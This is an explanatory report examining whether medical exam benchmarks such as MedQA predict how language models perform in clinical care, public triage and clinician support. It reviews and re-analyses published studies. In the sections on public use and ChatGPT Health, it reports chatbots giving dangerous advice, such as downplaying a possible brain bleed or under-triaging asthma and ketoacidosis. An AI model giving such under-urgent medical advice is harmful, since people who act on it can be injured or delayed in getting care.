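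A hospital would therefore need to measure calibration and choose its cut-off on its own cases, and it would need many cases to confirm a low error rate. If 4 of 200 confident answers were wrong, the observed error rate would be 2%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 5%.

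## Do benchmark scores predict performance on clinical tasks?

Across a wide range of models, those with higher MedQA scores usually do better at clinical tasks. The link is much weaker among the leading models, which are the ones a hospital is most likely to choose between. MedQA scores are therefore less useful to a hospital that cannot test all of these models on its own patients' cases. The hospital also cannot tell from even a very high score how often a model will make mistakes on real cases.

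### What makes a test valid?

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, borrow the methods psychologists use to check their own tests. Their running example is the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire. Researchers cannot measure depression directly, so they need indirect evidence that the questionnaire works. They need the same kind of evidence for medical benchmarks, because they cannot measure a language model's medical ability directly either.

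Criterion validity is the degree to which a test score predicts an outcome outside the test. Researchers have compared scores on a depression questionnaire with clinicians' diagnoses and with later suicide attempts. For MedQA, a suitable outcome would be a model's accuracy in diagnosing real patients.

Content validity is how well a test covers what it is meant to measure. In 1982, Moran found that the questionnaire fully covered six of the nine official criteria for depression, only partly covered sleep and eating, and left out agitation. A medical benchmark would have low content validity if many of its questions were about diagnosis and almost none were about adjusting treatment.

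Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If MedQA measures diagnostic reasoning, its scores should agree with other measures of diagnostic reasoning and should not mainly reflect something else, such as skill at ruling out wrong options. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that criterion and content validity are evidence for construct validity, and that researchers validate an interpretation of the scores, not the test itself. MedQA scores could therefore be good evidence that a model knows the material on the US licensing exam but poor evidence that it can manage patients.

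### Why an exam can reveal more about a doctor

Licensing exams have some criterion validity for people. Norcini and colleagues (2014) linked doctors' scores on the US licensing exam to their patients' outcomes. This does not show that a model's score on similar questions predicts patient outcomes.

Human candidates also bring clinical training that the exam does not test. They have spent years in medical school, partly on hospital wards, learning to question and examine patients and to notice when someone is getting worse. Their exam scores can still predict how well they do these things, because students who study hard and reason well tend to become good at both the exam and patient care.

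A language model has had no such training, and it may have learned from text only the medicine that exams test. But models may have a general ability that improves both their exam answers and their clinical work. Only a comparison across models can show which is closer to the truth.

### MedQA questions matched to hospital cases

Alaa and colleagues tried to test this with records from a large academic medical centre. They translated the correct answer to each MedQA question, which was either a drug or a diagnosis, into a standard medical code. They then found ten progress notes in which doctors had listed the same drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". This gave them ten real cases for each exam question that supposedly required the same knowledge.

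Their main measure is

$$\alpha = P(\text{correct on a hospital case} \mid \text{correct on the matching MedQA question}).$$

This measure is a model's accuracy on only the hospital cases whose exam question it answered correctly. The first three columns of figures below come from the paper. The last is calculated from them, assuming that every question counts equally.

| Model | MedQA (%) | All hospital cases (%) | Cases whose question it got right, α (%) | Cases whose question it got wrong (%) |
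|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75 | 36 | 45 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 71 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 61 | 37 | 49 | 18 |
| Chimera Llama | 60 | 45 | 48 | 41 |
| Biomerge | 57 | 36 | 49 | 19 |
| Llama 3 | 54 | 48 | 56 | 39 |
| Orpomed | 49 | 24 | 38 | 11 |

Every model did worse on the hospital cases than on MedQA, by 6 to 43 points, probably partly because the hospital cases came without answer options. The ranking also changed, with Llama 3 coming sixth of seven on MedQA and first on the hospital cases.

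The MedQA and hospital columns are almost uncorrelated, at about −0.06, where 1 would be a perfect positive correlation and 0 none. But seven models are too few to establish that MedQA scores don't predict accuracy on hospital cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.7, which includes both strong negative and strong positive correlations.

The correlation is sensitive to GPT-4's result of 28%, which may be a poor measure of its medical knowledge because the model often gave no answer to the hospital notes. Without GPT-4, the correlation rises to 0.18, which is still weak and very uncertain.

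The paper's text does not always match its results. It describes the correlation as "modest", but the table implies almost none. It names eight models, but the table has only seven, with OpenBioLLM missing. It also ranks GPT-4 first on MedQA, but PMY MedLlama scored four points higher in the table.

### Does a right exam answer predict anything?

Alaa and colleagues expected α to be close to 1 if MedQA had perfect criterion validity. It was only a little higher than each model's overall accuracy on hospital cases, so they concluded that right answers on the benchmark do not strongly predict performance on similar real decisions.

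That comparison understates the link. Overall accuracy already includes the cases whose exam question the model got right, so it will always be fairly close to α for a model that gets most questions right. It is more informative to compare those cases with the ones whose question the model got wrong. If $M$ is MedQA accuracy and $A$ is accuracy on all hospital cases, accuracy on the second group is

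$$\frac{A - M\alpha}{1 - M}.$$

PMY MedLlama's accuracy on the hospital cases was 45% when it had answered the matching exam question correctly, and works out to (0.36 − 0.75 × 0.45)/0.25, or 9%, when it had not. The published figures are rounded, so the 9% could be off by several points, but a gap would remain. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy on the hospital cases was 45% after a right exam answer and 23% after a wrong one.

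Some of that difference may only mean that common conditions are easier than rare ones in both settings. Even so, the exam indicated which topics a given model could handle, but it failed to rank the models in this small sample.

α alone also does not measure how well exam answers predict clinical ones. A model that got every hospital case right would have an α of 1 even if its exam answers were unrelated to its clinical answers. A low α can result from hard or badly matched cases as well as from an invalid exam.

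The matching was imperfect. A question about a heart attack whose answer is aspirin could be paired with a note about someone who has taken aspirin for years and came in with a broken wrist. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that a shared answer may not be the best measure of clinical similarity. They present the work as a demonstration that hospitals could run such checks on their own records without sharing them, which is the better-supported conclusion.

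### What the exam leaves out

The same study checked MedQA's content by sorting its questions and the hospital notes into 15 clinical situations, such as making a diagnosis, managing treatment and considering side effects. MedQA covered a range of them but had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. It also used software to count the medical concepts in each text. The hospital notes contained far more concepts than the MedQA questions, and many of those concepts were irrelevant to the decision being made.

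The study of System 1 models suggests that some of the missing kinds of work are harder for models than the exam, which would make this narrow coverage matter more. System 1 models return a probability for each option without writing an answer. Yang and colleagues divided their tasks into six types before analysing the results. The table gives the average AUROC of the best of the four models on each task, where 0.5 is chance.

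| Type of task | Mean AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, such as exam questions | 0.94 (0.92–0.97) |
| Finding information stated in a text | 0.93 (0.91–0.94) |
| Clinical judgement from text | 0.83 (0.73–0.93) |
| Recognising the type of image or body part | 0.89 (0.84–0.94) |
| Findings on two-dimensional images | 0.84 (0.81–0.87) |
| Findings on CT or MRI volumes | 0.69 (0.60–0.79) |

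The clinical judgement tasks required combining several facts about a patient, for instance to decide how urgently someone in an emergency department needs care. The best model chose the right level of urgency 56% of the time, compared with 85% for triage nurses. At classifying genetic variants, a simple points-based rule scored 95% and the best model 73%. Clinicians or expert annotators did better than the best model in six of the ten tasks that allowed a comparison.

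The triage result does not directly apply to models that reason before they answer. These models score 3 to 5 points higher on average, which would leave most of the 29-point gap with the nurses, but reasoning might help more with triage than with the average task. Accuracy also weights all errors equally, so placing a patient one level too high counts the same as sending a dying patient to the waiting room.

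The wide interval for clinical judgement shows how much these tasks differed. Its upper end, 0.93, is as high as the average for finding stated information. A hospital therefore learns little from knowing that a task involves clinical judgement, and would have to test the model on the particular decision it wants to hand over.

### From the first symptoms to the diagnosis

MedQA vignettes usually supply the history, examination findings and test results all at once. Doctors start with much less. They draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and order tests to narrow it down.

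In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 published teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. They presented each case in stages, asking about the differential diagnosis, then the tests, the final diagnosis and the management. Medical students scored the replies against the manual's answers.

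The models were best at the final diagnosis. Mass General Brigham's announcement of the study, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, reports that all of them got it right more than 90% of the time once they had all the relevant information. Their failure rate on the differential diagnosis was often above 80%.

"Failed" has a strict meaning here. The questions asked for every answer that applied, and a reply failed unless it included all the right ones and none of the wrong ones. Suppose a question has eight possible answers and a model judges each of them correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. The chance of a perfect reply is

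$$0.8^8 = 0.17,$$

so the model would fail 83% of such questions while being right about most of the individual conditions.

The study's other results fit that reading. Overall accuracy, which gave some credit for partly correct replies, was between 81% and 90% for every model. By that measure, differential diagnosis was about 21 points below final diagnosis, which is a real weakness but much smaller than one would infer from the failure rates. Mass General Brigham goes further than the paper in saying that all the models failed to produce an "appropriate" differential more than 80% of the time, but a list with one condition too many could be appropriate in practice and still be scored as a failure.

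Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. The failure rates alone do not establish this, because a model also fails if it lists too many conditions. No clinicians took the same test, so it is also unclear how often a doctor's list would match the manual exactly. The team left optional reasoning settings off, which may have lowered the scores of some of the strongest models.

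To reward models that do evenly well at every stage, the team plotted accuracy on five axes and calculated the area of the resulting pentagon as a share of the largest possible one. For accuracies $a_1$ to $a_5$ in order around the chart, this is

$$\frac{a_1a_2+a_2a_3+a_3a_4+a_4a_5+a_5a_1}{5}.$$

A model with the same accuracy $a$ on every axis scores $a^2$. Much of the wider spread of these scores compared with ordinary accuracy comes from squaring, since they range from 0.64 to 0.78, the squares of 0.80 and 0.88. The paper presents the wider spread as evidence that the scores reveal differences hidden by ordinary accuracy, but the two measures rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

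Missing information lowers accuracy even when a model only has to name the most likely condition. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* tested older models on 104 difficult cases, with the details of each case revealed in stages. With only the symptoms and physical examination, the best model identified the main diagnosis 42.2% of the time. With basic laboratory and imaging results, the best figure rose to 55.9%. An exam that includes all the findings will therefore overstate how well a model performs at the start of a case. The rise is not a sign of poor reasoning, since doctors would presumably improve with more information too.

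### Evidence that higher scores go with better clinical performance

An exam can still be useful for comparing models that are less accurate on clinical tasks. If every model scored 30 points lower on hospital work than on MedQA, the MedQA scores would overstate their clinical ability but still rank them in the correct order.

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) provides the most varied evidence on ranking. MedHELM is a collection of 37 benchmarks, 12 of them newly built from health records. Twenty-nine clinicians helped define the tasks, which range from suggesting diagnoses to writing discharge instructions and assigning billing codes. The study tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 and ranked them by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons each won.

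MedQA is one of the 37 benchmarks, and in the published scores a model's MedQA result has a correlation of about 0.85 with its overall win rate. With nine models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.97, so it is fairly certain that the relationship is positive but unclear how strong it is. The correlation is about 0.63 for MedMCQA and about 0.44 for PubMedQA. The low PubMedQA figure is consistent with the earlier finding that PubMedQA scores hardly distinguish strong models from weak ones, though nine models are too few to rank the three benchmarks by correlation.

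The 0.85 is slightly inflated because MedQA counts toward the win rate. A stricter check excludes clinical decision support, the category that contains MedQA, and uses only the other four categories.

| Category | Range of scores | Correlation with MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research assistance | 0.65–0.75 | 0.76 |
| Clinical note generation | 0.74–0.85 | 0.74 |
| Patient communication and education | 0.76–0.89 | 0.60 |
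| Administration and workflow | 0.53–0.63 | 0.43 |

Models that did well on MedQA tended to do better in every category, including ones with no obvious connection to exam questions. This would be expected if performance on both depended on a general ability. The correlation was weakest for administrative work. With so few models, a correlation below about 0.67 could easily be due to chance.

The ranges in the table do not show that models are better at writing notes than at administration, because scores in different rows are not directly comparable. Three language models graded most of the written tasks, while other tasks required an exact match with a recorded answer. The model graders agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another, but neither agreement was high (0.47 and 0.43, where 1 is perfect).

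MedHELM itself is more pessimistic about whether scores predict performance on medical tasks, but it discusses general benchmarks, not medical exams. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from the 86th percentile on general leaderboards to the 44th on medical tasks, and GPT-4o from the 80th to the 56th. With nine models, one place in the ranking equals 11 percentile points, so GPT-4o fell about two places. DeepSeek R1 was at or near the top of both rankings.

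Similar evidence comes from the comparison of general models with commercial clinical tools, in which the general models did better on MedQA questions and also on health conversations and clinicians' real questions.

### Why the link weakens among the best models

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured the potential for harm in models' advice. Clinical tools made fewer severe errors than general models on their benchmark, NOHARM, which comes from the ARISE network. It uses 100 real requests from primary care doctors to specialists at Stanford, plus 1,000 edited versions. These requests keep many of the gaps in context and distracting details that exam writers remove.

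For each case, three doctors rated every plausible action on a nine-point scale, according to how far its benefits outweighed its harms. They also rated how much harm would follow from taking a wrong action or omitting a right one. A model's precision is then the share of its recommendations that were appropriate, and its recall is the share of appropriate actions that it recommended. The main score combines them as

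$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

with a severe error counting 24 times as much as a mild one. Among the 28 models in the main comparison, the worst gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 22.6% of cases.

The team compared these results with the models' scores on other benchmarks, including MedQA and tests of general reasoning. They report $R^2$, the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line fit to the other explains.

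| Median $R^2$ over the other benchmarks | All models | Top half |
|---|---|---|
| Main NOHARM score | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Rate of severe errors | 0.53 | 0.09 |

Across all the models, other benchmarks predicted severe errors well. Their $R^2$ of 0.62 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.79, close to the one between MedQA and the MedHELM win rate. Among the better models, the same benchmarks predicted very little about which ones would make severe errors. These figures are medians over several benchmarks, so those for MedQA alone could be higher or lower.

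The drop has a partly statistical explanation. Correlations shrink when researchers look only at people or models with similar scores, just as height predicts little about success among professional basketball players. If the standard deviation of the benchmark scores in the top half is a fraction $u$ of its value among all models, and the scatter around the line stays the same, then $R^2$ becomes

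$$\frac{u^2R^2}{u^2R^2 + 1 - R^2}.$$

For the upper half of a bell-shaped distribution, $u$ is about 0.6, and an $R^2$ of 0.62 would fall to 0.37, or to about 0.20 if $u$ were 0.4. MedQA scores bunch even more tightly near the ceiling. Among the nine general models whose 2026 scores appear earlier, the standard deviation of the top five scores is about a fifth of that for all nine.

The weak relationship among leading models may therefore only reflect how similar their MedQA scores are, and it doesn't prove that medical knowledge stops mattering for them. A half-point difference on MedQA still wouldn't help a hospital choose between two of these models, because it is mostly chance and predicts almost nothing about safety.

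The choice of models also helps to explain why the two versions of the NOHARM paper reached different conclusions. The first, from December 2025, covered almost only models less than a year old, and it concluded that neither recency, size nor general benchmark scores reliably predicted safety. The 2026 version added older models and found a clear relationship across the full range. It also used a different main score, which may account for some of the difference.

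Errors in the exam scores could weaken the correlation further. Wu and colleagues took other benchmark results from public leaderboards. Their MedQA scores came from the Vals AI leaderboard, which has the implausibly low score for Llama 4 Maverick. A few errors that large would make a valid exam look like a poor predictor.

NOHARM can also detect omissions that MedQA misses. More than 80% of the severe errors on NOHARM were omissions, where a model failed to recommend something the patient needed. A MedQA question asks for a single best answer, so a model can get full marks by naming the right drug without mentioning the blood test that should come first or the symptoms that mean the patient should return.

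## What happens when people use a high-scoring model for medical decisions?

In most of the tests so far, researchers decided what the model read and graded its reply directly. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own symptoms decides what to mention and what to do with the answer, so a model that can identify the right diagnosis may still not help. In an Oxford-led experiment, people who used a model did no better than people who relied on search engines and their own judgement. Doctors who reviewed clinicians' notes in Kenya found fewer errors when the clinicians had a model's help, but neither of two large studies there showed that patients recovered better.

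### Members of the public with a chatbot

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about patients at home with common conditions and agreed on the right level of care for each. The choices were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

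The team randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group. They chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Naming any one condition on the doctors' list counted as correct. The team also gave each full scenario directly to each model 60 times.

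| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which would put its success rate at up to about 48%. Bean and colleagues summarise both results as no better than the control group's, which understates this difference. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care. Across all four groups, people chose the right level of care 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and they tended to underestimate how urgent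 the problem was.

In the University of Oxford's announcement, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the study, concludes that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The experiment tested whether a chatbot is better than what people already use at home. It did not test her conclusion directly, because nobody in the control group saw a doctor.

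The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out a scenario. People who are actually ill may describe their symptoms better because they can feel them, or worse because they are frightened. Failing to name a condition is less serious than choosing the wrong level of care, since a patient can go to hospital without knowing the diagnosis.

### Where the conversations failed

When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one about 69% of the time, and participants left many of those suggestions out of their answers.

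Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Some replies were misleading. In two conversations, the model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details. In two others, it expanded on a single term not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, Australia's emergency number.

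The most dangerous example involved a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the second participant had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign of a bleed.

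Participants often failed to use the models' good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. The conditions in participants' final answers were correct 38.7% of the time, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking the good suggestions. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition more often than the other two models, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions.

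How participants used the models also affected the results. Several mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the answers they could get. One explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But some participants recovered from the models' errors. When Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, the participant redirected the conversation and reached the right answer.

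### Did MedQA or simulated patients predict the problem?

Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios and ran the three models on them, with five worked examples in the prompt. For each scenario, they compared each model's score on the related questions with its users' results. The MedQA score was higher in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for the level of care. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

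There was also almost no correlation between exam scores and users' results, but this finding is uncertain because the sets of questions were small. Only six questions concerned tinnitus, so one more right answer would raise that score by 17 percentage points. Random variation of that size can hide a real correlation. Three models are also too few to test whether people do better with the model that has the highest MedQA score. The evidence for a large gap between exam scores and users' results is much stronger than the evidence for a lack of correlation.

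Simulated patients are a cheaper alternative to human volunteers. The team told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in total. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for human participants.

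The simulated patients' results also did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. If a scenario that was ten points easier for simulated patients were also ten points easier for people, a line fitted to the results would have a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care, and zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. A slope below 1 is partly to be expected, because the simulated patients were either always right or always wrong in 26 of 30 cases, while people's results varied. A slope of zero means the simulation gave no useful information about how hard each scenario would be for people.

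### ChatGPT Health and written emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it that month with written cases, not patients, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without objective findings such as laboratory results. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, three physicians set the right level of urgency using guidelines from 56 medical societies.

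The team ran each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which produced 960 replies. The conditions were combinations of the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. The team instructed the chatbot to answer with one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), even if it would normally ask a question first.

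Half of the vignettes had a single correct answer.

| Right answer | Replies | Correct (%) | Not urgent enough (%) | Too urgent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2 | – | 64.8 |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| C: see a doctor in 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9 | 1.2 | 21.9 |
| D: emergency department now | 64 | 48.4 | 51.6 | – |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 replies (52%), meaning it rated them as less urgent than they were, but those replies covered only two conditions. It under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 replies and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. During peer review, the team added four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent all 128 of those cases to the emergency department.

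Over all six conditions, ChatGPT Health therefore under-triaged in 33 of 192 replies, or 17%. The Medical Economics headline *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) is too broad. Neither figure estimates the real-world rate, because both depend on which emergencies the team chose. One referee pointed out in the published peer review that the 16 variations had little effect on most answers. The 64 emergency replies therefore provide much less information than 64 separate cases would.

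Where the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, the share of changed recommendations rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. The chatbot's crisis message for people with suicidal thoughts was unreliable. In one scenario where the patient had identified a method, the message appeared in all 16 runs without objective findings and in none of the 16 runs with them.

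OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios", because health conversations in ChatGPT do not usually unfold that way. The referees had raised similar concerns about the prompts and forced letters. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that complete, well-organised cases should be easier than real messages, so ChatGPT was unlikely to perform better in real use. That may be true for a single message, but in a conversation the chatbot can ask for missing information.

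### How much did the answer format matter?

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues ran the same 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, through six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region. They varied whether the case used the original wording or a patient-style rewrite, and whether the model replied with a letter or in free text. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also served as judges and converted each free-text reply into a letter.

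| Wording and type of answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes (%) | Emergencies under-triaged, 4 vignettes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, letter | 81.8 | 16.7 |
| Original, free text | 80.6 | 35.4 |
| Patient-style, letter | 84.4 | 20.8 |
| Patient-style, free text | 78.7 | 50.0 |

The free-text failures were less serious than they look. The judges classified every one as C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, get medical care that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. The scale has no option between "24–48 hours" and "now", so advice to get care the same day counts as a failure. A physician who reviewed 23 of the free-text replies rated 20 as safe.

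Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that a rate that changes this much with the format reflects how it was measured. They acknowledge that the models generated new replies for each format, and so may really have given less urgent advice in free text. In an earlier experiment by the same group, the format had the opposite effect. On an asthma case written by a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 25 of 25 free-text replies and in none of 25 when it had to choose a letter.

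In every format, no more than a third of replies to the original asthma vignette without test results sent the patient to the emergency department. Even for this vignette, the answer key is debatable, since the reviewing physician did not agree that it was an emergency. The 52% figure is therefore poor evidence of how often ChatGPT Health endangers users, though the study found that the product could underestimate a worsening condition.

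### Clinicians with a model

In early studies, language models helped physicians little or not at all, even though trained clinicians should be better than the public at deciding what to tell a model and which suggestions to accept. Bean and colleagues cite a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which a language model did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning on written cases. In another study they cite, by Brodeur and colleagues, physicians with a model did only marginally better than those without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

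The results were better when the model checked clinicians' work without being asked. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult around GPT-4o, a general model without medical fine-tuning. The prompt included local guidelines and worked examples, so this was not zero-shot. The tool read the electronic record as the clinician filled it in and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician had to open and acknowledge a red alert but could ignore the advice.

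Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the rollout in 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinical officers, who have completed three years of training and a supervised internship. The study reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians used the notes to rate a sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

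The team reports the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to prevent one error. Together, these give the error rate without the tool. For diagnosis, a 16.0% reduction and 18.1 visits per error prevented imply a rate of

$$\frac{1}{18.1 \times 0.160} = 0.345,$$

or about 35%. The table gives results for the main period, March 1 to April 18, 2025, with the error rates calculated in this way.

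| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Approximate error rate, without → with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% (21.9–40.5) | 28% → 19% |
| Tests ordered | 10.3% (1.0–18.8) | 35% → 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9–24.2) | 35% → 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8–18.3) | 57% → 49% |

Some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes more than better care. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and the physicians could judge only what the notes contained. Pairs of physicians also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error. Visits took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

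In a follow-up call eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered the call. Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Two patients died, one in each group. In both cases the tool had generated relevant red alerts, but one clinician had no access to them and the other may not have seen them.

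A larger test of patient outcomes followed between April and July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

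Michigan Public (2026) reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the AI group had slightly more of them. The adjusted result can still favor the AI group because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's. A modest benefit is possible, but the trial does not establish it. According to Michigan Public, treatment failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people.

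Reviewers again preferred the AI group's records. In 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents these ratings as better clinical decision-making. But Agweyu and colleagues found no significant improvement in antibiotic or antimalarial prescribing, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure. These outcomes are more direct measures of what clinicians did.

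### Would newer models do better?

OpenAI has objected that the Oxford study used an older version of ChatGPT and says the company has since fixed some of the problems, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ between August and October 2024, so the models are old. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on benchmarks, but question whether users would benefit.

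More medical knowledge could not have helped much with naming conditions, because the models alone were already right about 95% of the time. However, they chose the correct level of care in only 56.3% of cases, so even participants who followed their advice perfectly would often have been wrong. Better models could remove some of those errors, but although GPT-4o alone was 16 points more accurate than Llama 3 alone, users of neither model did significantly better than the control group.

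Newer models still make triage errors. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models on the 60 ChatGPT Health vignettes. With the original prompt, the models scored 81.8%, hardly better than ChatGPT Health's 80.0%. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 replies that underrated the urgency of a psychiatric emergency. The chatbots' stated confidence was high in all 23, so it would not have warned the user.

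A model that asks better questions could recover some of the information users leave out. In the tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 37% of free-text replies asked the patient at least one direct question, but the test ended before anyone could answer. Google's chatbot had longer exchanges with 98 real patients at one hospital, taking their medical histories while physicians watched (Live Well News, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*, 2026). The physicians never had to stop a conversation on preset safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. With 98 patients, the true rate of safety stops could still be 3% or more. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show whether the patients would have fared better or worse without the chatbot.

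None of these studies repeats the Oxford comparison by randomly assigning members of the public to a current model or to their usual sources. A newer model might give fewer contradictory replies and a shorter, more accurate list of conditions, which would make the right one easier to pick out, but the user would still have to act on it.

Even clinicians often do not follow a model's good advice. In the 2026 Penda trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinicians' decisions justified in only 28.4% of cases.

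During the 2025 rollout, Penda reduced unresolved red alerts without waiting for a stronger model. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

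## What can go wrong when a score is used to justify deployment, and what should be tested instead?

In the Oxford experiment, models that did well on exam questions were little help to the people who consulted them. Companies still promote clinical tools with exam scores, often from narrower tests than they imply. A hospital that relies on such a score assumes that the result carries over to its patients, its language and the exact model it will run, and that a high average rules out dangerous mistakes.

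### What the companies tested

In July 2023, OpenEvidence announced that its model was the first AI to score above 90% on the US medical licensing exam. Its founder, Daniel Nadler, said that each extra correct answer reflected knowledge that "could translate into life or death for a patient" if doctors used the system. OpenEvidence (2023) explained on its website that it had used the official 2022 sample exam, not the licensing exam itself, and had removed the questions with images, which left 325.

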